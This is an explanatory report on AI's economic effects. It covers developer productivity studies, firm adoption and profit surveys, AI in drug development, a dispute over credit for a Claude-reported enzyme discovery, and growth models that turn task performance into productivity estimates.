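If benchmark progress carries over to output, developers should get more done when they switch to a better model. Demirer and colleagues found some evidence of this among people who adopted Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, within three weeks of its release. The tool's effect on their commits was fairly stable with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out.

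He and colleagues could not separate the effect of better models from the effect of growing experience with AI. When they added a fictitious model release to their calculation, in a month without a real one, it seemed to raise output as much as the real releases did. Any gradual improvement at the company could therefore look like the effect of a new model.

On June 12, 2026, a US export control order cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

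The share of code changes that developers added to a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available. The interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so there may have been no real difference. Developers also didn't slow down while Fable 5 was suspended. They opened 4.8 changes a day before it came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards.

But the share of changes accepted had little room to rise, because it was already about 93% before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of the changes, developers had accepted 95% of their own work. The measure therefore mostly reflects whether developers were satisfied with their own changes. A better model could have helped them attempt harder changes without affecting the share accepted. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days before the suspension, so its users had little time to change how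 they worked.

Hua also studied developers who upgraded to newer models during 2026. They completed 2.4% more changes a week than developers who did not switch, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. Five upgrades in a year would raise a developer's output by about 13% if each added 2.4%, and by 61% if each added 10%. The study is good evidence that one upgrade makes no large difference within a week, but it cannot show how much a year of better models adds.

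### How many firms use AI, and does it pay?

The US Census Bureau asks firms every two weeks whether they use AI. In November 2025 it broadened the question from using AI in "producing goods or services" to using it in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). If the accounting software firm used AI only to write job advertisements, it could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

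The new wording makes AI adoption appear to have jumped. About 9% of firms used AI in mid-2025, based on the old question. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the share at 18% between November 2025 and January 2026, based on the new question, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* gives an employee-weighted share of only 11% for the old question, and says this share had recently fallen by a percentage point.

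Adoption rates can be compared over time only within one version of the question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that use on the new version ranged from 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. TechInformed, citing a government working paper, puts it at just over 21% for the second quarter as a whole. Between December and early May, use rose about three points in five months. At that rate, half of all firms would use AI in about four years.

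Other surveys find much higher figures because they ask different people about different kinds of use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey of individuals in which about 41% used generative AI for work. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) reports on a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in four countries, published by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) covers a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had gone through Goldman's training programme. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) gives McKinsey's results.

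| Who answered | When | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US firms, old Census question | Mid-2025 | about 9% |
| US firms, new Census question | November 2025–January 2026 | 18% |
| US firms, new Census question | Second quarter of 2026 | just over 21% |
| US individuals, generative AI for work | November 2025 | about 41% |
| Executives in four countries, any AI technology | November 2025–January 2026 | 69% |
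| Alumni of Goldman Sachs's programme | August 2026 | 86% |
| McKinsey's respondents, regular use in at least one function | May–June 2026 | nearly 90% |

The Census figures are the best guide to the typical American firm because the sample is nationally representative. But the typical firm is small, and most people work for larger ones. Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard shows that in August 2026 about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI, compared with more than a third of the largest. AI use can also be very light. In the NBER survey, executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week, and 28% never used it.

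Profits have changed less than adoption. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents credit AI with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit, essentially unchanged from the 39% that Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) found the previous year. Only about 6% say that AI accounts for at least 5% of profit and call its effect significant, and that share is also flat. But 80% say AI has made them personally more productive.

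Some of those 80% may be wrong about how AI has affected them, as the developers in METR's first trial were. Real gains can also fail to show up in a firm's accounts. If the accounting programmer finishes early and nobody changes the release schedule, the firm earns nothing extra. If the firm releases more features but its rivals do too, competition may force them all to cut prices. Customers then benefit while profits stay flat, so flat profits don't prove that output is unchanged.

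### What AI companies' revenue can show

According to Mint, the bank JPMorgan estimated that annual AI revenue would have to reach about $650 billion to justify the planned investment, compared with about $50 billion at the time. The $50 billion figure predates 2026 and is out of date, but investors follow adoption so closely because revenue would have to grow so much.

Many AI developers are private companies, so their revenue figures often come from their own statements or from unnamed people quoted in the press. Outsiders may not be able to check a company's statement, but someone is accountable for it. Figures from unnamed sources are weaker evidence, particularly if the company is raising money and someone benefits from a high number.

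Both kinds of report often give *annualised revenue*, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a fast-growing company, this is much more than its revenue over the past year. Suppose a company takes in $1 billion in January and its revenue grows by 10% a month. Its annualised revenue in December is about $34 billion, but its actual revenue for the year is only about $21 billion.

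Adding up the revenue of several AI companies can count the same money more than once. If an accounting firm pays $100 for a coding tool, the tool's maker might pay $70 of that to a model developer, which pays $50 to a data centre operator. The three companies report $220 in revenue between them, although the customer spent only $100.

AI companies' revenue can also grow much faster than their customers' output, so revenue growth can greatly overstate AI's effect on output. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while the number of code changes per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

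The higher spending may still have been worthwhile. If a developer costs her employer $15,000 a month and AI makes her 46% more productive, the extra work is worth $6,900, or about eight times the $856 spent on AI. If AI raises her useful output by only 5%, the extra work is worth $750 and her employer loses money on the AI. The AI company's revenue is $856 in both cases. Firms will presumably spend less on AI if they don't see gains, and about 20% of McKinsey's respondents say that operating costs have already constrained their use of it.

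### Productivity and jobs in the wider economy

In the NBER survey, 89% of firms said that AI had not affected their productivity between 2023 and 2025. The average effect on sales per employee was a gain of 0.29% over the three years, or about 0.1% a year. An effect that small would be undetectable in the national statistics of a country whose productivity growth normally varies between 1% and 3% a year.

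The executives expect larger gains from 2026 to 2028, with AI raising productivity by 1.4% on average and by 2.3% in the US. The US figure would add almost 0.8% a year, which might eventually be visible in national statistics. But 60% of firms expect no effect, so the average depends on a minority that expects large gains. The executives also answered before most of 2026's models came out.

Adding up only what firms save by using AI would exaggerate the national gain, because one firm's savings can be another's losses. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that small businesses that often use AI estimate that they save 16% of revenue by doing work they would otherwise pay outsiders to do, and lose 7% because their own customers do the same.

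Few firms report that AI has changed the size of their workforce. More than 90% of those in the NBER survey said it had no effect on employment from 2023 to 2025. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of the small businesses using AI said it had not changed their staff numbers, while 6% said it had led them to cut jobs and 5% to add them. The businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey do not represent all small firms, and the percentages do not show how many jobs each business cut or added.

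Employers expect larger cuts than they have made. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, and about half that share reported a reduction in 2026. The share expecting cuts in the coming year has risen to 39%. In the NBER survey, executives expect AI to reduce employment by 0.7% by 2028, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries, but American employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%.

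The executives expect employment in the US alone to fall by 1.2% over three years. If everyone affected kept looking for work and nobody found any, the unemployment rate would rise by a little over one percentage point in that time. The rise would be smaller if some found jobs elsewhere. An ordinary recession could easily hide such an effect or be mistaken for it.

Firms can also adjust to AI without raising unemployment. PYMNTS found that small businesses were about four times as likely to skip a hire because of AI as to lay someone off. Suppose the accounting software firm has 20 programmers and normally hires two graduates each year to replace two who leave. If it hires nobody for a year, its programming staff shrinks by 10% without layoffs. If the two graduates it would have hired take other jobs, perhaps worse paid, unemployment does not rise.

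AI's effect on jobs may appear first among young people in occupations that use AI heavily. But a fall in jobs for young programmers would not be enough to show that AI was the cause, because firms also stop hiring beginners when borrowing becomes expensive or when they hired too many people in earlier years. A better test would compare young and experienced workers at the same firm, in jobs that AI can do and jobs that it can't. If a firm hired fewer junior programmers but as many junior receptionists as before, high borrowing costs would be a less convincing explanation, although the firm might still have hired too many programmers earlier.

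## How soon could faster biological research reach medicine and industry?

A drug company that has found a promising molecule still has to test it in animals and then in people, while a software company can release a new feature as soon as it passes review. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites estimates that developing a drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion. AI that does well on written biology tests could speed up part of this work, but the benefit to patients depends on which stages take longest and where most drugs fail.

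### The stages of drug development

Drug developers start by choosing a *target*, usually a protein involved in the disease, and designing a molecule that acts on it. They then test the molecule in cells and animals. If it seems safe enough, they run three phases of trials in people, and a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the results.

The trial figures in the table are the FDA's, as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The discovery time comes from Singh (2026), *AI in drug discovery*. The review time is based on a psoriasis drug from Takeda, which the FDA accepted for priority review in September 2026 and expects to decide on in early 2027. The animal testing time is an assumption.

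| Stage | Duration | Share that moves on | What AI could shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 3–4 years | – | Reading papers, analysing data, designing molecules |
| Further laboratory and animal tests | 1.5 years (assumed) | – | Planning and analysis |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, 20–100 people | Several months | about 70% | Planning and analysis |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | about 33% | Planning, choosing patients, analysis |
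| Phase 3: benefit and safety, 300–3,000 patients | 1–4 years | 25–30% | Planning, finding patients, analysis |
| Review | About half a year (priority) | – | Writing the application |

The three pass rates imply that about 6% of drugs entering trials succeed. But *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, a Reuters report published by KSL, says regulators approve around 12% of them. If 12% is right and the first two pass rates hold, about half of the drugs in phase 3 succeed, rather than a quarter.

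AI already helps with the early stages. In August 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 of 15 chosen targets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. Two outside laboratories tested the designs, though Anthropic reported the results itself. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude Opus 5 also analysed a laboratory's raw chemical data in about 20 minutes and calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's figure of 96.33%.

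A molecule can attach to its target and still harm patients or do nothing for them. Testing for this takes time that software can't eliminate, because a trial that treats people for a year lasts at least a year. KSL reports that investment in AI drug discovery more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, to $8.4 billion, but that most of it goes to areas such as molecule design. The industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials.

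### Faster discovery or fewer failures?

Suppose a drug takes 3.5 years to discover and 1.5 years to test further in the laboratory and in animals. Phase 1 takes six months, phase 2 takes 18 months, phase 3 takes three years and the review takes six months. The drug reaches patients after 10.5 years. Many drugs take longer, partly because companies need time between stages to raise money and recruit patients.

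If AI cuts discovery time to a tenth, or about four months, the drug arrives after 7.35 years, which saves just over three years (30%). Even instant discovery would save only 3.5 years. A tenfold reduction is optimistic, because discovery includes making and testing molecules. The best documented case is rentosertib, a lung drug from the AI company Insilico Medicine. According to Singh, it went from target to candidate in 18 months, which saved about two years.

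AI could instead lower the failure rate of drugs in trials. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from companies built around AI advance from phase 2, compared with 29% across the industry. If nothing else changed, that improvement would raise approvals from 12 to about 19 per 100 drugs entering trials.

The next table compares the two gains for a hypothetical industry that sends 100 new candidates into trials every year. It counts approvals from the day the industry starts work on its first candidates.

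| Scenario | First approvals | After 15 years | After 20 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10.5 years | 54 | 114 | 234 |
| Discovery in a tenth of the time | 7.35 years | 92 | 152 | 272 |
| 45% advance from phase 2, not 29% | 10.5 years | 84 | 177 | 363 |

Faster discovery gives a one-time gain of about 38 drugs, because the same number of drugs per year starts arriving three years sooner. Fewer failures add almost seven drugs every year, so their total passes the gain from faster discovery after about 16 years. Fewer failures also mean more phase 3 trials, which the industry would have to pay for.

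It is uncertain whether AI has achieved this second gain. City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* describes a 2024 analysis in which 40% of AI-discovered drugs succeeded in phase 2, a rate its researchers considered comparable to that of other drugs. This is close to the other figure for AI drugs, 45%, so the main disagreement is about how often ordinary drugs succeed. If they also succeed about 40% of the time, AI has improved the odds little or not at all. Both figures for AI drugs are based on few drugs, and in a sample of ten, one more success would raise the rate by ten percentage points.

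The 2024 analysis found that 80% to 90% of AI-discovered drugs passed phase 1, well above the industry average. But phase 1 mainly tests safety, and Bilodeau cautions that the advantage may not last in later trials.

Some companies try to predict failures by simulating trials. BioinvestGPT, a Copenhagen start-up, gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results came out, and five of the first six were correct. It wrongly forecast success for a Novartis heart drug. Random guessing would have an 11% chance of doing at least that well, so six trials are not enough to show that the method works.

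### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The table shows three leading candidates and one that failed.

| Drug and developer | Condition | Status in November 2026 | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Nimbus, Takeda) | Psoriasis | FDA decision due in early 2027 | Phase 3: clear or almost clear skin in 69–71% of patients, 11–13% on placebo |
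| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Lung scarring | Phase 3, main results expected in late 2029 | Phase 2a: lung capacity up 98.4 mL on the top dose, down 20.3 mL on placebo |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Phase 3, main results expected in late 2028 or early 2029 | No phase 3 result yet |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Did not advance beyond an early-stage trial | Failed |

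Zasocitinib clearly works against psoriasis. In Takeda's two main trials, patients on zasocitinib were more than twice as likely to have clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks as patients on apremilast, an existing pill, for which the rate was about 30%. In a later trial, more than 2.5 times as many patients reached completely clear skin on zasocitinib as on Sotyktu, a rival pill, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*.

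AI's contribution is less clear. Nimbus combined machine learning with physics-based simulation to assess more than 13,000 compounds against a known target. The company's research president rejects the description "first AI-approved drug". Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and that is the step AI could speed up most. Even if the FDA approves the drug on schedule, approval will come more than six years after that step.

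Rentosertib is a better test because, according to Insilico, AI found both the target and the molecule. The phase 2a result is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks. The phase 3 trial began in September 2026 and will treat about 320 patients in China for a year each. Its main results are due about three years after the first dose, since 47 hospitals and clinics must first recruit the patients. Insilico's chief scientific officer, Ren Feng, told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not yet shown a higher success rate in trials, mainly because too few have completed the late stages.

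### Who discovered the new enzyme system?

AI's contribution to basic research can be hard to identify, whereas a drug trial has a clear result. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports that Claude found a previously unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene is next to a row of repeated DNA sequences that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

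About 950 agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look, work that would take an expert weeks or months, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that session records show Claude noticing the repeats while it read the raw DNA. The enzyme system's function is still unknown.

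Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that his group had studied the same system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The group had not published the work. In elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, he says Claude had access to his thesis draft, his laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators.

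Mestre says he can't prove that Anthropic used his work. He told CNN that the information may have reached the model through training, but he finds it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists knew more beforehand, and guided the search more, than the word "autonomous" suggests. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, which carries the CNN report, also quotes the biologist Ilya Finkelstein, who points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

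Other researchers had come close to the same finding. A 2021 paper on one of the viruses identified the enzyme but did not describe the repeats or a neighbouring gene that seems to belong to the system, according to Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026). A team that included Stanford researchers posted a report of similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes in the same week as Anthropic.

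When Anthropic's researchers pasted the DNA into the prompt, the company's four most capable models spotted the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the same data came in files with a set of analysis tools, one model's rate fell to 32%, often because it never read a long enough stretch of DNA. So current models can spot the pattern when given the right sequence. The tests can't show whether Claude's training included related work, or how much the scientists' choice of enzyme narrowed the search.

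Any estimate of how much AI speeds up biology depends on whether Claude built on earlier human work. If Claude started from nothing, it did in a day what might have taken an expert months. If the agents were following up ideas that people had developed over four years, the 21 hours don't include most of the work. A fairer test would have independent scientists choose the database and the question, and use a model whose training data they could inspect.

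### Could AI compress decades of biology into a few years?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. In his view, much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, such as CRISPR, and many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. Many copies of a capable AI model could serve as those researchers. In September 2026 he told the UN Security Council to expect "profound progress in the near future" on ancient diseases.

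Critics reply that intelligence isn't the main constraint. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that biology eventually needs robots that can do the fiddly, one-off experiments a good student does, and that "we aren't really close". Regulators approved the first CRISPR-based medicine in 2023, 36 years after researchers first described CRISPR repeats.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly better than the alternative, so a much better drug would need less testing. The psoriasis results partly support this. By a standard calculation, a trial with about a dozen patients per group would usually detect a difference as large as the one between zasocitinib and placebo. But Takeda's data come from nearly 3,000 patients. A company needs many patients to find rare harms, however well its drug works. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000,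 the company must treat about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

The 10.5 years in the example is also the time for one drug, while Amodei's claim is about total progress. Many drugs can go through trials at once, so after an initial wait, a few years could bring decades' worth of medicines. But testing ten times as many candidates at today's average cost would raise yearly spending on trials from $140 billion to $1.4 trillion. Choosing better candidates would be cheaper. If 12% succeed now, the same number of candidates would yield about eight times as many drugs if they all succeeded.

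That would require predicting how a drug affects a whole person. Michael Levitt, who won a Nobel Prize for computer models of chemistry, said in Shanghai in 2026 that there are good models of atoms and proteins but "we don't have good computer models for patients". Better models of patients would therefore do more to make Amodei's forecast come true than speeding up molecule design further. Regulators could also shorten the wait, and in autumn 2026 US health officials announced measures to speed up trials.

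### Products that need no human trials

Biological research also produces enzymes for detergents, food processing and laboratories. Many of these products need safety checks but no trials on patients, so faster discovery can bring them to customers sooner. Yoon and colleagues note that researchers have already found industrial enzymes by searching sequence databases like the one Claude used. Taq polymerase, a well-known laboratory enzyme from a bacterium in a Yellowstone hot spring, became the basis of a standard method for copying DNA. If the new enzyme system proves useful, laboratories could likewise use it as a research tool years before any patient receives a treatment based on it.

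Suppose a company wants an enzyme that removes stains in cold water. It spends a year searching for one, a year improving and testing it, and two years learning to produce it cheaply in large tanks. If AI cuts the search to a tenth of the time and halves the time for improvement and testing, the enzyme reaches the market after 2.6 years instead of four. That saves 35% of the time, close to the 30% for the drug, but the enzyme company finds out much sooner whether its product works and can try again if it doesn't.

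Production then becomes the bottleneck. Microbes that make plenty of an enzyme in a flask may make far less in a tank that holds thousands of litres, and engineers have to run the tank to find out. Customers may also have to change their equipment. A detergent maker can switch enzymes fairly easily, but a chemical company may need a new plant to replace an oil-based process with a biological one. It has little reason to build that plant while the old one is still profitable.

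## How do economists turn task performance into growth?

A faster search for enzymes lowers costs in one small industry. To estimate the combined effect of many such savings, economists multiply the affected tasks' share of a country's costs by the average saving on those tasks. If the tasks account for 5% of costs and AI makes them 20% cheaper, the country can produce about 1% more with the same labour and capital. This rule is a version of Hulten's theorem and is accurate only for small changes.

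### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known estimate comes from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, who circulated it in 2024 and published it in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He calculates it from four numbers.

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US work in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | Ratings from 2023 of which tasks language models could speed up |
| Share of exposed tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of computer vision |
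| Labour saved on those tasks | 27% | The average of two early trials, in writing and customer service |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | Industry accounts |

Multiplying the first two numbers gives the share of the economy that AI changes, 0.199 × 0.23, or about 4.6%. Multiplying the other two gives the saving on those tasks, 0.27 × 0.535, or about 14.4% of their total cost. The product of 4.6% and 14.4% is a rise in total factor productivity of 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year.

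Acemoglu then lowers the estimate to 0.53% because the two trials covered tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, and he expects smaller savings on tasks without these features.

### Which inputs have changed since

The 27% saving has held up fairly well. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI multiplied developers' output by 1.46, which means each code change took about 32% less labour. Using 32% instead of 27% raises Acemoglu's total only to about 0.8%. Programmers also use AI more than most people, so the average worker may save less.

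The two task-share numbers are more out of date. The exposure ratings date from the year GPT-4 was released, and that model had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. The 23% comes from computer vision, where firms often had to pay for their own systems, so it is a weak guide to language models that firms can rent. The table shows how much these inputs matter, using invented values in the last three rows.

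| Scenario | Exposed | Worth automating | Labour saved | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's values | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Saving from He and colleagues | 19.9% | 23% | 32% | 0.8% |
| More tasks exposed | 50% | 23% | 27% | 1.7% |
| More of them worth automating | 50% | 60% | 27% | 4.3% |
| Larger saving as well | 50% | 60% | 50% | 8.0% |

In the last row, AI adds almost 0.8% a year to productivity growth. Most of the increase over Acemoglu's result comes from the share of work affected, which is 30% instead of 4.6%.

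The exposed share also depends on whether economists count tasks or hours. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated how American workers divide their time among nearly 18,000 tasks in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*. They combined survey data on how often workers do each task with a language model's ranking of which tasks take longest, and required each occupation's tasks to add up to seven hours a day. They then applied an updated version of the exposure ratings behind Acemoglu's first number.

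About 44% of massage therapists' tasks are exposed to AI, but these tasks, mostly planning and record-keeping, take up only 16% of their working time. For actuaries, the exposed share rises from 37% of tasks to 89% of time, because analysis and calculation fill most of their day. Measuring exposure by time instead of by number of tasks lowers it for most occupations but raises it for the most exposed ones, so the effect on Acemoglu's total depends on what each occupation earns. The time estimates are rough, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues checked the rankings with only 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations. The workers' answers agreed moderately well with the estimates.

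A more basic objection is that the rule covers only savings on existing work. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu leaves out the most important channels, such as faster research, which could double productivity growth. His ten-year limit partly answers this for medicine, because even instant discovery of the earlier example's 10.5-year drug would leave seven years of testing and review. The limit is a weaker answer for software and AI research, where people can use a discovery within weeks.

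### Bottlenecks in numbers

The simple rule also goes wrong when savings are large. On the accounting software firm's new feature, writing the code was 40% of the work. Suppose an agent makes it ten times as fast. The other 60% takes as long as before and the coding shrinks to 4%, so the project takes 64% of its original time and is 1 / 0.64, or 1.56, times as fast. In general, if a share s of the work becomes k times as fast, the whole becomes

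1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

times as fast. However fast the coding gets, the project can never become more than 1 / 0.6, or 1.67, times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

After the first tenfold speed-up, coding makes up only about 6% of the remaining work, so a second would shorten the project by less than 6%, compared with 36% for the first. Anyone who kept using the original 40% would expect another 36% reduction. Something similar has happened in whole economies. As farming and manufacturing became much more productive, their share of spending fell, while the share spent on services that improve slowly, such as teaching, rose. Economists call this the Baumol effect.

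Once a task is fast, speeding up other tasks helps more than speeding up the same one again. If the agent in the example also took over most of the testing and review, so that 80% of the work became ten times as fast, the project would be 3.6 times as fast. If it still only wrote code, but a hundred times as fast, the project would be 1.66 times as fast.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that checking AI's work will become the main bottleneck, because computing keeps getting cheaper but checking takes human time. If people in the example had to spend a tenth of the original project time checking the agent's code, the project would be only 1.35 times as fast.

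This argument is theoretical, and firms can hand some of the checking to AI. The company that He and colleagues studied did so and did not have to undo a larger share of changes. But Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer can miss the same faults as the AI whose work it checks.

### The elasticity of substitution

The limit of 1.67 assumes that a project always needs coding and other work in the same proportions. In practice, a firm with very cheap code might build three rough versions of a feature and let the customer choose, instead of spending weeks on a specification.

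The *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily people can switch like this. If coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, people use about σ% more of it relative to other work. At σ = 0 the proportions are fixed, as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 1 the share of spending on each kind of work stays constant, and there is no upper limit on the gain. Between 0 and 1 a limit remains, but it is higher than Amdahl's law implies. The formula becomes

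gain = ((1 − s) + s · k^(σ − 1))^(−1 / (1 − σ))

where the gain is output compared with before, from the same labour. If AI does its share of the work at no cost and without limit, the term with k disappears and the gain is (1 − s)^(−1 / (1 − σ)).

Three published models of AI and growth use values of 0.5, 0.61 and 0.67, according to Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The table applies the formula to each value.

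| σ | 40% of work ten times as fast | 40% of work free | 90% of work ten times as fast | 90% of work free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.56 | 1.67 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 7.1 | about 370 |
| 0.67 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 7.2 | about 1,070 |

When AI makes work ten times as fast, the three published values of σ give similar results. When AI does 90% of the work for free, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.67 raises the limit more than tenfold. Economists who agree on what AI can do may therefore disagree widely about explosive growth because they assume different values of σ.

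Tadepalli notes that the growth models rely on estimates of how easily machines replace labour in general, and that nobody has estimated σ for AI doing research. The closest study looked at how easily computing power can replace researchers. It found that computing power can do so very easily if one counts all research computing, but not at all if one counts only experiments at the scale of the largest models.

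### From a time horizon to a share of work

These formulas use s, the share of work that AI can do, which can't be read directly from a time horizon. Suppose the accounting programmer's 40-hour week consists of thirty 20-minute tasks, five two-hour tasks and one 20-hour task. An agent that can do any task that takes up to four hours could take over 35 of her 36 tasks but only half of her hours.

The conversion therefore requires knowing how working hours are distributed across tasks of different lengths. Tadepalli estimates this for AI research, using four assumptions:

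- The length of a task is the time a human expert needs for it.
- An agent can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer.
- Each task counts in proportion to the hours it takes.
- Above four hours, the share of hours in tasks longer than T falls in proportion to T^(−k), a pattern called a Pareto distribution.

He estimates k at 1.31 from the 96 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite that people had completed under timed conditions. Each doubling of the horizon then divides the remaining human work by 2^1.31, or about 2.5, so AI takes over about 60% of it. With other data and cut-offs, k ranges from 0.52 to 1.87, and the share that AI takes over ranges from 30% to 73%.

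Tadepalli needs only the rate at which human work shrinks. The same formula gives an implausible answer for how much work is left. In his sample, tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours. A 40-hour horizon is ten times as long, so it would leave 0.74 × 10^(−1.31), or about 4%, of AI research to people. Yet OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents still failed about two thirds of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks.

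One reason is reliability, since an agent with a 40-hour horizon fails half of the 40-hour tasks and some much shorter ones. If an employer needs 80% success and the horizon at that success rate is one-fifth as long, it can trust the agent with tasks of up to eight hours. Longer tasks account for 37% of the hours in Tadepalli's sample.

Accounting for familiarity with the project reduces the share further. Someone who knows the project and works five to 18 times as fast as METR's newcomers would finish those eight hours of work in between 27 minutes and about an hour and a half. In METR's first developer trial, where people worked on their own projects, half of the tasks took longer than 1.2 hours. An agent limited to tasks of up to an hour and a half would cover less than half of the hours in that trial, and one limited to 27-minute tasks would cover very few.

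Both samples are also poor guides to ordinary jobs. METR chose its tasks to test AI, and none of the 96 took people longer than 18.5 hours, so any estimate for longer tasks is an extrapolation. In the trial, METR asked developers for tasks of no more than about two hours.

The time shares from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cover almost all US occupations but, as they point out, don't measure how long each task takes. An actuary who spends a third of her time on statistical analysis might be doing many one-hour tasks or a single project that lasts months. Her time share would be the same either way, but an agent with an eight-hour horizon could do all of the one-hour tasks and perhaps none of the project.

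### When the work is AI research

Tadepalli models one of the channels missing from Acemoglu's calculation, in which AI speeds up AI research. He asks whether progress could keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed.

In the model, this requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't become the bottleneck. AI also has to do more research with each unit of computing power. Otherwise the company has to spread the same number of automated researchers over more and more tasks.

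The first condition looks easier to meet. In Tadepalli's central estimate, each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the limit set by human tasks about 11-fold but makes AI only about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the twofold gain the model requires. Both conditions hold in 49% of his simulations, a share he says is not the probability of such an acceleration. Published estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and the model leaves out the computing power that experiments use.

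### At what budget is AI cheaper than a person?

Acemoglu's rule also requires an estimate of the cost saving on each task, which depends on the price of AI. Longer tasks need more computation, so AI could in principle become more expensive than people as it takes on longer tasks. But Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found in METR's data that the cost of a successful AI attempt, relative to the human cost, has not risen from one leading model to the next. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles about every three months.

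That comparison covers only the AI's successful attempts, but an employer also pays for failures and for checking. Suppose a person would charge $400 for a task and an agent costs $12.50, which is 1/32 as much. The agent succeeds half the time, checking its work costs $50, and a person does the task whenever the agent fails. The average cost per task is $12.50 for the agent, $50 for checking and $200 for the person, or $262.50 in total, a saving of 34%. Making the agent free would raise the saving only to 38%, while raising its success rate to 80% would raise the saving to 64%. For tasks like this, reliability matters much more than the price of computation.

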